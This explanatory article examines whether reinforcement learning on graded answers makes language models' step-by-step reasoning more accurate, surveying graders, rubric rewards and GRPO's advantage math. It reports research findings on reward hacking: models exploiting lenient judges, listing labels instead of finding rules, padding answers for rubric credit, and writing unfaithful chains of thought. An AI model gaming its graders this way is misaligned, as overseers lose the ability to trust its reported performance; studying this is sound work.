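# Whether Reinforcement Learning on Graded Answers Makes Language Models' Step-by-Step Reasoning More Accurate

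## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning on graded answers trains language models to solve problems. The model writes out its working and a final answer, a grader scores the response, and a training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call the resulting models reasoning models, and these have made large gains in mathematics, programming and science since late 2024. Most of the evidence for those gains comes from final answers, which are what most graders check. Whether the working has also become more logical and factually accurate is a separate question that is harder to measure.

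### Training by imitation and training by score

A language model takes in text and predicts what is likely to come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the field, describes the first stage of training, called pre-training, as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights. Weights are the strengths of the connections inside the model. Developers often add supervised fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller set of chosen examples. When the examples are text, both stages train the model to imitate them. If they are worked solutions to algebra problems, the model is trained to predict every word of every solution.

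In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempt rather than copying a text, and receives a number as a score. When a program can compute that score by checking the answer, as it can for a sum or for code that comes with tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They usually compare the trained model with its base model, which is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

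The best-known public example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained the model without first having it imitate worked solutions. The company rewarded only a correct final answer and a layout that put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each response against others to the same question. The reward did not assess the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find. Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

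Such a model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines reasoning in the everyday sense as arriving at a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. A chain of thought has that outward form, so *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that it uses "reasoning" for the observable behavior and leaves open whether that behavior is reasoning in any deeper sense.

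There is a good argument that writing steps down should help. A transformer, the design behind most language models, does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that a search of unknown length does not fit within that limit. A model that writes down intermediate results can read them back and continue for as many steps as the problem needs.

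The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then fitted each line of the riddle to that answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the correct answer, a coffee bean. However, its chain is somewhat muddled and includes the claim that a candle gets ground down as it burns. A grader that only compared the final answer with "coffee bean" would have given it full marks.

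### What the grader compares

In practice a graded answer template is a stored correct answer, a stored list of correct steps, or a marking scheme. (DeepSeek uses "template" in another sense, for the layout of the prompt.) Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used both of the stored kinds on the same grade-school word problems, which makes them easy to compare. With a reference answer $a^*$ and a model's answer $\hat{a}$, the outcome reward is

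$$R_{\text{outcome}} = 1 \text{ if } |\hat{a} - a^*| < 10^{-5}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The process reward looks at the working instead:

$$R_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{total steps}},$$

where a step counts as correct if it matches an intermediate calculation in the stored solution, within the same tolerance.

A marking scheme, or rubric, is a list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses for scoring. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses one to evaluate chains of thought, though not to train on them. The judge scores each chain from 1 to 5 on four criteria. One of these is factuality, where a 5 requires every statement to be accurate and grounded in the problem. Nwadike and colleagues treat rubrics as a fallback for problems that can't be checked mechanically, and consider rubric scores weaker evidence.

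A simple arithmetic problem shows how much depends on the choice. Asked to reduce 16/64, someone crosses out the 6 on the top and bottom and writes 1/4. The answer is correct, but the step is invalid because digits are not factors. The same step would wrongly reduce 16/65 to 1/5. Suppose the stored solution divides the top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4. Four chains of thought would then score as follows.

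| Chain of thought | Grader of final answers | Grader that matches results to the stored steps | Grader that judges whether each step follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so 1/4 | 1 | 2 of 2 | all valid |
| Cross out the sixes; the top becomes 1 and the bottom 4, so 1/4 | 1 | 2 of 2 | invalid |
| Halve top and bottom four times: 8/32, 4/16, 2/8, 1/4 | 1 | 3 of 8 at most | all valid |
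| 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 3, so 1/3 | 0 | 1 of 2 | second division invalid |

The grader of final answers checks only "1/4" or "1/3", so it gives the first three chains the same score. The column for matched results is more surprising. Crossing out earns full marks there because the numbers 1 and 4 appear where the stored solution has them, while repeated halving loses marks for taking a legitimate route that the stored solution does not contain. *StructReward* (2026), which builds a reward of this type for models that work with images as well as text, states that the quantity measures agreement with reference results, "not general semantic correctness".

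Only the grader in the last column distinguishes crossing out from dividing. That grader has to be a person, a proof checker or a trained model. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that if a trained grader rewards steps for looking plausible, the language model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

A correct final answer that rests on at least one invalid step is an unsound success. Papers usually call it a false positive.

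### Five tests

"Consistent with reality" is too loose a phrase to measure. It covers at least five properties of a response:

1. The final answer is correct.
2. Each step is valid, meaning that it follows from the question and the steps before it.
3. The facts stated along the way are true.
4. The model abstains, for example by writing "I don't know", when it has no means of knowing.
5. The written steps are what produced the answer. Researchers call this faithfulness.

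A response can have almost any of these without the others. Crossing out the sixes gives a correct answer by an invalid step, and this also happens on much harder problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), cites a 2024 benchmark in which invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. The models tested are now old, so the figure shows that the problem was once common but is little evidence of how common it is today.

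Valid steps can also lead to a false conclusion if they start from a false premise. In "Einstein was born in 1879 and lived to 86, so he died in 1965," the arithmetic is correct, but Einstein died at 76, in 1955.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example of the reverse case, in which the statements are true but the inference is bad. The task is to find how many of 200 students like at least one of basketball and chess, given that 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. The chain correctly computes 80 basketball fans and 60 chess fans, then adds them to get 140. The addition counts twice the 40 students who like both, so the correct answer is 100.

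Abstention is also distinct from correctness. A model that confidently answers "heads" when asked how a coin landed in another room will be correct half the time, but it has no grounds for the claim. A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood, but it wouldn't solve anything either.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to see, because it can't be judged from the written steps alone. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models as models that "show their working", and that working is faithful if it is what produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest checking this directly by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. Suppose a model has memorized from its training data that 16/64 equals 1/4, but writes out the division by 16 anyway. Its steps are valid and its answer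 is correct, but it fails the check because altering the division would not change the answer. A model whose answer really does depend on crossing out digits passes the check, even though that is not a valid way to simplify fractions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) gives an example using ordinary questions. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes argued for "yes" both times, and each argument read well on its own. A bias toward "yes" would explain the two answers better than either argument does. Rates of this behavior reached 13% among production models but were far lower for two reasoning models of the time, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on.

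### Validity, coherence, grounding and usefulness

Claims that a model's steps have become "better" can mean several things, even leaving aside facts and faithfulness. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four categories.

Groundedness is a reasoning step's agreement with the question and any documents supplied with it. If a supplied document gives Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York, a step that puts it in Chicago is ungrounded. A grounded step can still be false, because the document it agrees with may be wrong.

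Validity concerns the inference. The stricter definition requires a step to follow from what comes before it, while the looser one requires only that the step not contradict what came before. In mathematics, validity mostly means correct calculation.

In the survey, a step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no 42 has appeared, though the step may still be valid if a reader could work out from the question where the 42 came from. The survey acknowledges that coherence is a matter of judgment, since people disagree about which steps are too obvious to write down.

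A step is useful, or has utility in the survey's terms, if it contributes to a correct final answer. The survey gives the example of a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7. The step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 5 = 9 is just as valid but not useful, because 9, 6 and 7 cannot make 24. Many researchers measure usefulness as the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given step, which is easy because it requires only the reference answer. By that measure, crossing out the sixes is about as useful as a step can be. Confusing usefulness with validity has practical effects. Lee and Hockenmaier report that graders trained on usefulness were significantly worse at detecting invalid steps than graders trained on validity, even when both started from the same model.

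"Coherence" causes the most trouble because papers define it differently. The survey would call the chain about basketball and chess coherent but invalid, because everything needed for the addition is present but addition is the wrong operation. Samineni and colleagues define coherence as the absence of errors in the steps, so they would call the chain incoherent, since a misapplied rule is an error. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) would call it coherent, because it requires only that a chain be a recognizable attempt at the question, even if the numbers are wrong.

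From here on, coherence means the absence of visible local errors. It is weaker than validity, because a chain in which a checker finds no such errors may still fail as an argument. Samineni and colleagues warn against reading a gain in coherence as a gain in sound reasoning.

### Two rival expectations

How should we expect rewarding correct answers to affect a model's reasoning steps? Bengio and colleagues write that it helps models learn more reliable ways of solving problems. They also report a suspicion that the models' success may instead rest on sophisticated pattern matching, and they note that models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed logic. Palandye and colleagues ask whether the reasoning has improved or the models are just better at sampling plausible answers.

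The argument for the hopeful view is that grading catches bad methods. Crossing out the sixes gives the right answer for 16/64, but not for any of the other eight fractions from 16/61 to 16/69. (It turns 16/(60 + c) into 1/c, and the two are equal only if 15c = 60, so c must be 4.) A model that always crossed out the sixes would score one out of nine on these fractions, while a model that divided by common factors would score nine. With enough varied questions, training should favor sound methods because they generalize.

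However, the training questions may not vary in a way that exposes faulty methods. Crossing out the shared digit also gives the correct result for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, and a training set made of such cases would reward it every time. Real shortcuts are presumably more sensible and work more often. Nwadike and colleagues describe one in which the question, or thousands like it, appeared in the pre-training data, so the model can produce the answer by recall or familiar association without needing the steps. When the model would get the answer anyway, sound and unsound reasoning earn the same score, and adding more questions of that sort does not help.

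Headline results have not settled the question. Quanta Magazine describes how jarring it was to read a critique by Apple researchers, who found that reasoning models failed on surprisingly simple problems, and then see such models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Olympiad markers read the whole proof, not just the last line, so the medals are evidence that these models can write sound arguments. But the markers grade only the finished proof, not the chain of thought that came before it.

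If training selects sound reasoning, the share of responses with valid steps throughout, among those with correct answers, should rise during training. If it selects any steps that lead to the correct answer, valid or not, accuracy can rise while that share stays flat or falls.

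## How an answer is graded

What training selects depends on the grader, and four kinds are common for finished responses.

| Grader | What goes in | What comes out | What ties the score to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer and a reference answer | 0 or 1 | The work of whoever found the reference answer |
| Program tests | Code, plus inputs with their expected outputs | Usually 0 or 1 | The code's real behavior on the tested inputs |
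| Comparison by a model | The question, the response and a reference answer | Usually 0 or 1 | The reference answer, and the model's judgment that two wordings mean the same |
| Rubric | The question, the response and a list of weighted criteria | A number from 0 to 1 | The choice of criteria, and a judge's reading of the response |

### Matching answers and running tests

An answer-matching program first extracts the final answer from the response, usually from a box or tag specified in the prompt. It then puts the answer into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. It can compare the two as strings, as numbers within a tolerance, or as algebraic expressions that a symbolic mathematics program tries to prove equal. "I don't know" scores 0, like any wrong answer.

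The reference answer is the only link between the grade and the facts. That link is strong for a sum, because anyone can redo the calculation, but weaker where people labeled the data by hand. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a check that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that turn ordinary language into database queries.

When the reference answer is right, matching programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers, such as 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cover, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, usually rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that matching programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35%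 to 58% of the correct answers. Acceptance also depends heavily on the program's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds that these wrong rejections become more common as the trained model gets stronger.

Rejecting correct answers slows a model's learning and makes it somewhat less accurate, but the model rarely learns anything false as a result. It can learn odd habits, however. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

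This kind of grader accepts wrong answers less often, but one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

Of the four grading methods, program tests check an answer most directly, because they run the code. But they can miss errors in cases they do not cover. A sorting function that returns its input unchanged will pass if every test list is already in order. When researchers expanded the tests in the programming benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. Tests can also be too strict. In one study, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the known good repair.

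In one case from the survey, models got full marks without doing the reasoning that the task called for. An inductive-logic benchmark asks for a general rule that sorts examples into classes, but its checker tests only the labels that the rule produces. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Asking a model to compare answers

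A language model can recognize that "one half" and 0.5 are the same answer, so developers use one as the grader when answers vary too much for fixed rules. The grader reads the question, the response and the reference answer, then judges whether the response is correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with 13 such models on 168 mathematical answers that are hard to match to a reference answer, and trained models with each kind of grader. Using a strong model as the grader mattered most when the training answers were hard to check.

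The price is a different mix of errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that a grader rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the advantage of being right is

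$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

For the rule-based checker $J$ is 0.896, and for the language model it is 0.502. If the errors are random, theory predicts that learning slows in proportion to $J$, stops at zero and runs backward below it. Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after training in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, against 75.85% with clean rewards. (Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, collapsed at 30%.)

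Real graders do not make errors at random, however. If a judge tends to accept wrong answers written in a certain style, a model can learn to write them that way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based graders were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of responses but easier to exploit during training, where rewards rose without a matching improvement in real performance. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the trained model can find and reproduce the errors. They also warn against assuming that every model-based grader is lenient, since one they cover accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

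### Rubrics

Many questions have no single answer to match, so developers grade the responses with rubrics instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Developers can apply either kind to the finished response or to the reasoning steps.

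Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula for the yes-or-no version. For a question $x$ and response $\hat{y}$, let $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that criterion. With $k$ criteria, the reward is

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

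Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is "the final answer matches the reference answer", with weight 1, the formula reduces to the 0-or-1 outcome reward used in RLVR.

A question from their medical dataset shows what the extra lines do. A man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, which means his blood is too acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The reference answer applies a standard formula, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Four of the seven criteria in the rubric, slightly simplified, are:

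- applies the formula correctly (weight 5)
- recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (weight 5)
- explains that a partial correction avoids overcorrecting (weight 4)
- mentions that the blood values indicate severe acidosis and call for caution (weight 2)

The weights add up to 16. Here are four invented responses with their scores.

| Response | Criteria met | Rubric reward | Match with "150 mEq" |
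|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 780 mEq, recommends about 150 and explains why | Formula, dose, explanation | 14/16 = 0.88 | 1 |
| Calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it | Formula | 5/16 = 0.31 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq and explains why, with no calculation | Dose, explanation | 9/16 = 0.56 | 1 |
| Meets all four criteria, and adds that healthy blood has a pH of 6.8 | All four | 16/16 = 1.00 | 1 |

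The rubric distinguishes between responses that answer matching scores equally. It gives partial credit to the second response, whose arithmetic is right but whose advice is dangerous. The last response gets full marks despite a false claim about the pH of healthy blood, which is about 7.4, because none of the criteria covers that claim.

Partial credit is useful in GRPO training, where a model learns nothing from a question if all the responses in the group get the same score. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Their reward combined an automatic check of the search results with four criteria drawn from experts' explanations. Scores differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a 0-or-1 reward, and retrieval improved by up to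 6%.

*Rubrics as Rewards* tested the idea on longer answers in medicine and science. Language models that could see the reference answers wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, then judged Qwen2.5-7B's responses during GRPO training, with 16 responses per question. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and the formula combined the results. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, and this version did best overall. In relative terms, it beat training on a judge's direct rating, with no rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

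The gain from rubrics over a judge that had seen the reference answer was much smaller. In a follow-up experiment that trained on part of HealthBench, training with direct ratings led to a score of 23.9%, with ratings by a judge that saw the reference answer to 31.7%, and with rubrics based on the reference answer to 35.9%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from showing the judge the reference. Rubrics that a model wrote without the reference reached only 32.0%. The HealthBench figures may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test, so a model that had adapted to its grading would look better than it was. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions have fixed answers.

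### How rubric scores drift away from quality

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much adaptation of that kind takes place. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had a panel of three frontier models grade the same responses. Before training began, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority refused in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria, and in 6.8% it refused credit that the majority gave. For science the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B made roughly half as many errors in medicine and a third as many in science.

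Those rates come from responses that nobody had optimized against the judge. During training, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's new credit was unearned. With the stronger judge, the medical share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend.

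The judges mistakenly credited responses that contained only one of two required elements, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim. On the bicarbonate question, for example, a judge might accept "give the dose gradually" as an explanation of why overcorrection is dangerous.

A stronger judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the model's responses from before this training on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubric's weighting as a reason. It gave 90.2% of the weight to rewarding a response for containing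 something, and only 8.6% to checking truth or penalizing unwanted content. Longer answers with more claims earn more credit, and some of the added claims are false. Their evidence is correlational, and the panel also consists of language models. Still, the explanation is consistent with a result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, where removing the criteria that describe pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues think those criteria, which a language model had written, may have been too vague to catch real errors.

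### Making rubric rewards sturdier

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make grading criteria harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step. Criteria such as "well organized" recur across thousands of questions, so a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can collect the same credit each time. The method grades all responses to one question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

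They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for evaluation only. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score in medicine from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping about half the criteria didn't prevent this fall but reduced it to 16.4 points, and raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine, that average rose only from 28.2% to 30.1%.

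Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, instead leave as little as possible to the judge when grading answers to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a value that a program can check, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the reference. The extracting model never sees the reference, so it can't copy the right value. A judge handles the remaining criteria without seeing the image, because otherwise it might answer the question itself and credit the response with its own answer.

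The method also treats some criteria as essential, and a response that fails any of them gets a reward of zero. The rubric for the bicarbonate question labels both the formula and the dose as essential, so under this rule the response that recommends all 780 mEq would score 0 instead of 0.31. The response with the right dose but no calculation would also score 0.

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 73.5% on 15 benchmarks before training. Across three training sets, it averaged 76.4% to 77.4% with ordinary RLVR and 77.7% to 78.2% with this method. Yu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each method by its average on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates both results. Their audit of the grader is more informative here. On responses that never gave a final answer, the grader wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% without the checking program and 15.7% when the extracting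 model could see the reference. For wrong but plausible responses, the rates were 5.6%, 7.1% and 7.5%, in the same order. On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% in every setup, so testing only those would not have shown the difference.

Researchers can also study exploitation by deliberately giving a judge known biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight planted biases, six of which were exploited after 68 to 478 training steps.

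### Proofs that look like the marking scheme

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test for rubric grading because the reasoning is the answer. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three 2025 reasoning models wrote for 145 competition problems, and had experts score them from 0 to 7. Of the automatic graders they tested, ProofGrader came closest to the experts' scores. It gives OpenAI's o3 model a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its average error relative to the experts was 0.926 points.

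The marking scheme helped a lot. A single run of o3 overrated proofs by 0.92 points on average when it had neither the scheme nor a reference solution, and the average bias almost vanished when it had both. On one problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, o3 gave a proof 7 points without these materials, calling it "essentially correct", but found a fatal flaw and gave it 1 point when it had them.

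But ProofGrader still scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Two experts grading the same proof differed by more than one point 12.5% of the time. The researchers read 50 of the worst disagreements. Some proofs had scored well because their sections and lemmas followed the layout of the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. One of these, written by o3, made several correct manipulations, then rewrote a key condition incorrectly and concluded that a whole range of number pairs always satisfied it. In other cases ProofGrader treated a broken argument as a minor gap in the explanation. It also marked down a valid proof because the model had made a false start before giving it.

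These rates describe finished proofs written without training against ProofGrader. Ma and colleagues used it to choose the best of 16 proofs, not as a training reward. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 that expert selection would have achieved. Given what happened with medical rubrics, the 10.8% may understate the problem in training, because imitating the layout of a marking scheme is easier than finding a proof. Newer models presumably grade better than o3, but they also write more convincing wrong proofs. A formal proof checker would avoid these misjudgments, but someone must first translate the proof into its language.

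### What training takes from the verdict

GRPO makes a model more likely to produce whatever the grader accepts, so whether training makes its answers more accurate depends on the reference, the criteria and the judge. For the bicarbonate question, an existing dataset supplied the 150 mEq recommendation, one language model turned it into criteria, and another decided whether responses met them. If the recommended dose were wrong, training would teach the model the wrong dose, and a judge that applied the criteria more accurately would only teach it more reliably.

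A grade is an even less reliable sign of correct reasoning than of a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that what counts as a grading error depends on what the developer wanted. If the aim is valid reasoning, even a program that matches answers perfectly makes an error whenever it accepts 1/4 from someone who simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, and improving how it compares answers won't fix this.

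## How a reward for the final answer changes the steps before it

What a model learns from a grade depends on how the training algorithm applies that grade to the text before the answer. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, turns the grade into one number per response and applies that number to every token in the response.

### One number for every token

*DeepSeek-R1* sets out what the algorithm does with each question:

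1. The model writes a group of $G$ responses. For R1-Zero, $G$ was 16.
2. The grader gives each response a reward $r_i$. On a mathematics question, this is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar{r}$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the response's advantage:

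$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the response more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the last step in a simplified form. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ the probability that the model gives response $y_i$ to question $q$. The update then moves the weights in the direction

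$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid q), \qquad \text{where } \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,<t}).$$

The second expression is a sum over the response's tokens. Since $A_i$ multiplies the whole sum, every token's term gets the same weight. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can change a probability, and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

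Suppose the four chains for 16/64 from the first section's table make up one group. Three end in 1/4 and one in 1/3, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each of the three correct responses has an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. Training therefore reinforces crossing out the sixes as strongly as dividing by 16. In the wrong response, "16 ÷ 16 = 1" is a correct step, but training makes it less likely along with the mistake that follows it.

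A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are correct. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With 8 correct responses out of 16, these are +1 and −1. With only one, they are +3.87 and −0.26, so a lucky guess on a hard question gets almost four times the advantage of a correct answer on a question the model solves half the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong. Without the division, the lucky guess would get +0.94 and the correct answer to the easier question +0.50, a ratio of about two.

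### Why sound chains can still gain

If an unsound success earns as much as a sound one, it is not obvious why training should improve the reasoning at all. Wen and colleagues' answer is that unsound chains fail more often. They call a chain of thought correct, or sound, if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $p_c$ be the share of a model's chains that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound chain leads to a correct final answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. The average reward is then

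$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta,$$

and because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

The theorem states that if $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, so a reward based only on the final answer still favors sound reasoning on average.

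Take a question on which 20% of the chains are sound, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation about 0.49. A hundred responses would divide up like this:

| Chain | Final answer | Responses out of 100 | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 18 | +1.18 | +21.2 |
| Sound | Wrong | 2 | −0.85 | −1.7 |
| Unsound | Correct | 24 | +1.18 | +28.2 |
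| Unsound | Wrong | 56 | −0.85 | −47.7 |

The 20 sound chains gain 19.5 in total, an average of +0.97 each, and the 80 unsound ones lose the same total, an average of −0.24 each. The unsound chains have a negative average only because 56 of them end in a wrong answer. But 24 of the 42 responses that training reinforces here are unsound. An unsound chain that reaches the right answer still gets +1.18, while a sound chain that ends in a wrong answer, perhaps because of a copying slip in the last line, gets −0.85.

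### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. Wen and colleagues justify this by arguing that pre-training on huge amounts of text gives a model strong logical habits. They acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold, in which case training could reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to give the right answer.

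The algebra works for any way of sorting responses into two kinds, so the pressure could also reverse. Suppose a model has partly memorized the answer to a competition problem. It is right 90% of the time when it writes plausible working and gives the memorized answer, but only 60% of the time when it tries to derive the answer. If 20% of its responses are derivations, the mean reward is 0.84. The average advantage is then −0.65 for derivation and +0.16 for recall, so training teaches the model to stop deriving the answer.

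Wen and colleagues define soundness strictly, so a derivation with a slip in it counts as unsound. This makes it harder for unsound chains to match the reference answer more often than sound ones. That would still happen if the reference answer were wrong, because sound chains would then almost never match it.

A more common problem is probably that $\beta$ is too high. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight answer options, so a blind guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The company left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. For some questions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. Crossing out the sixes always gives the right answer for 16/64, so both are 1 on that question, and the theorem gives no reason to expect improvement.

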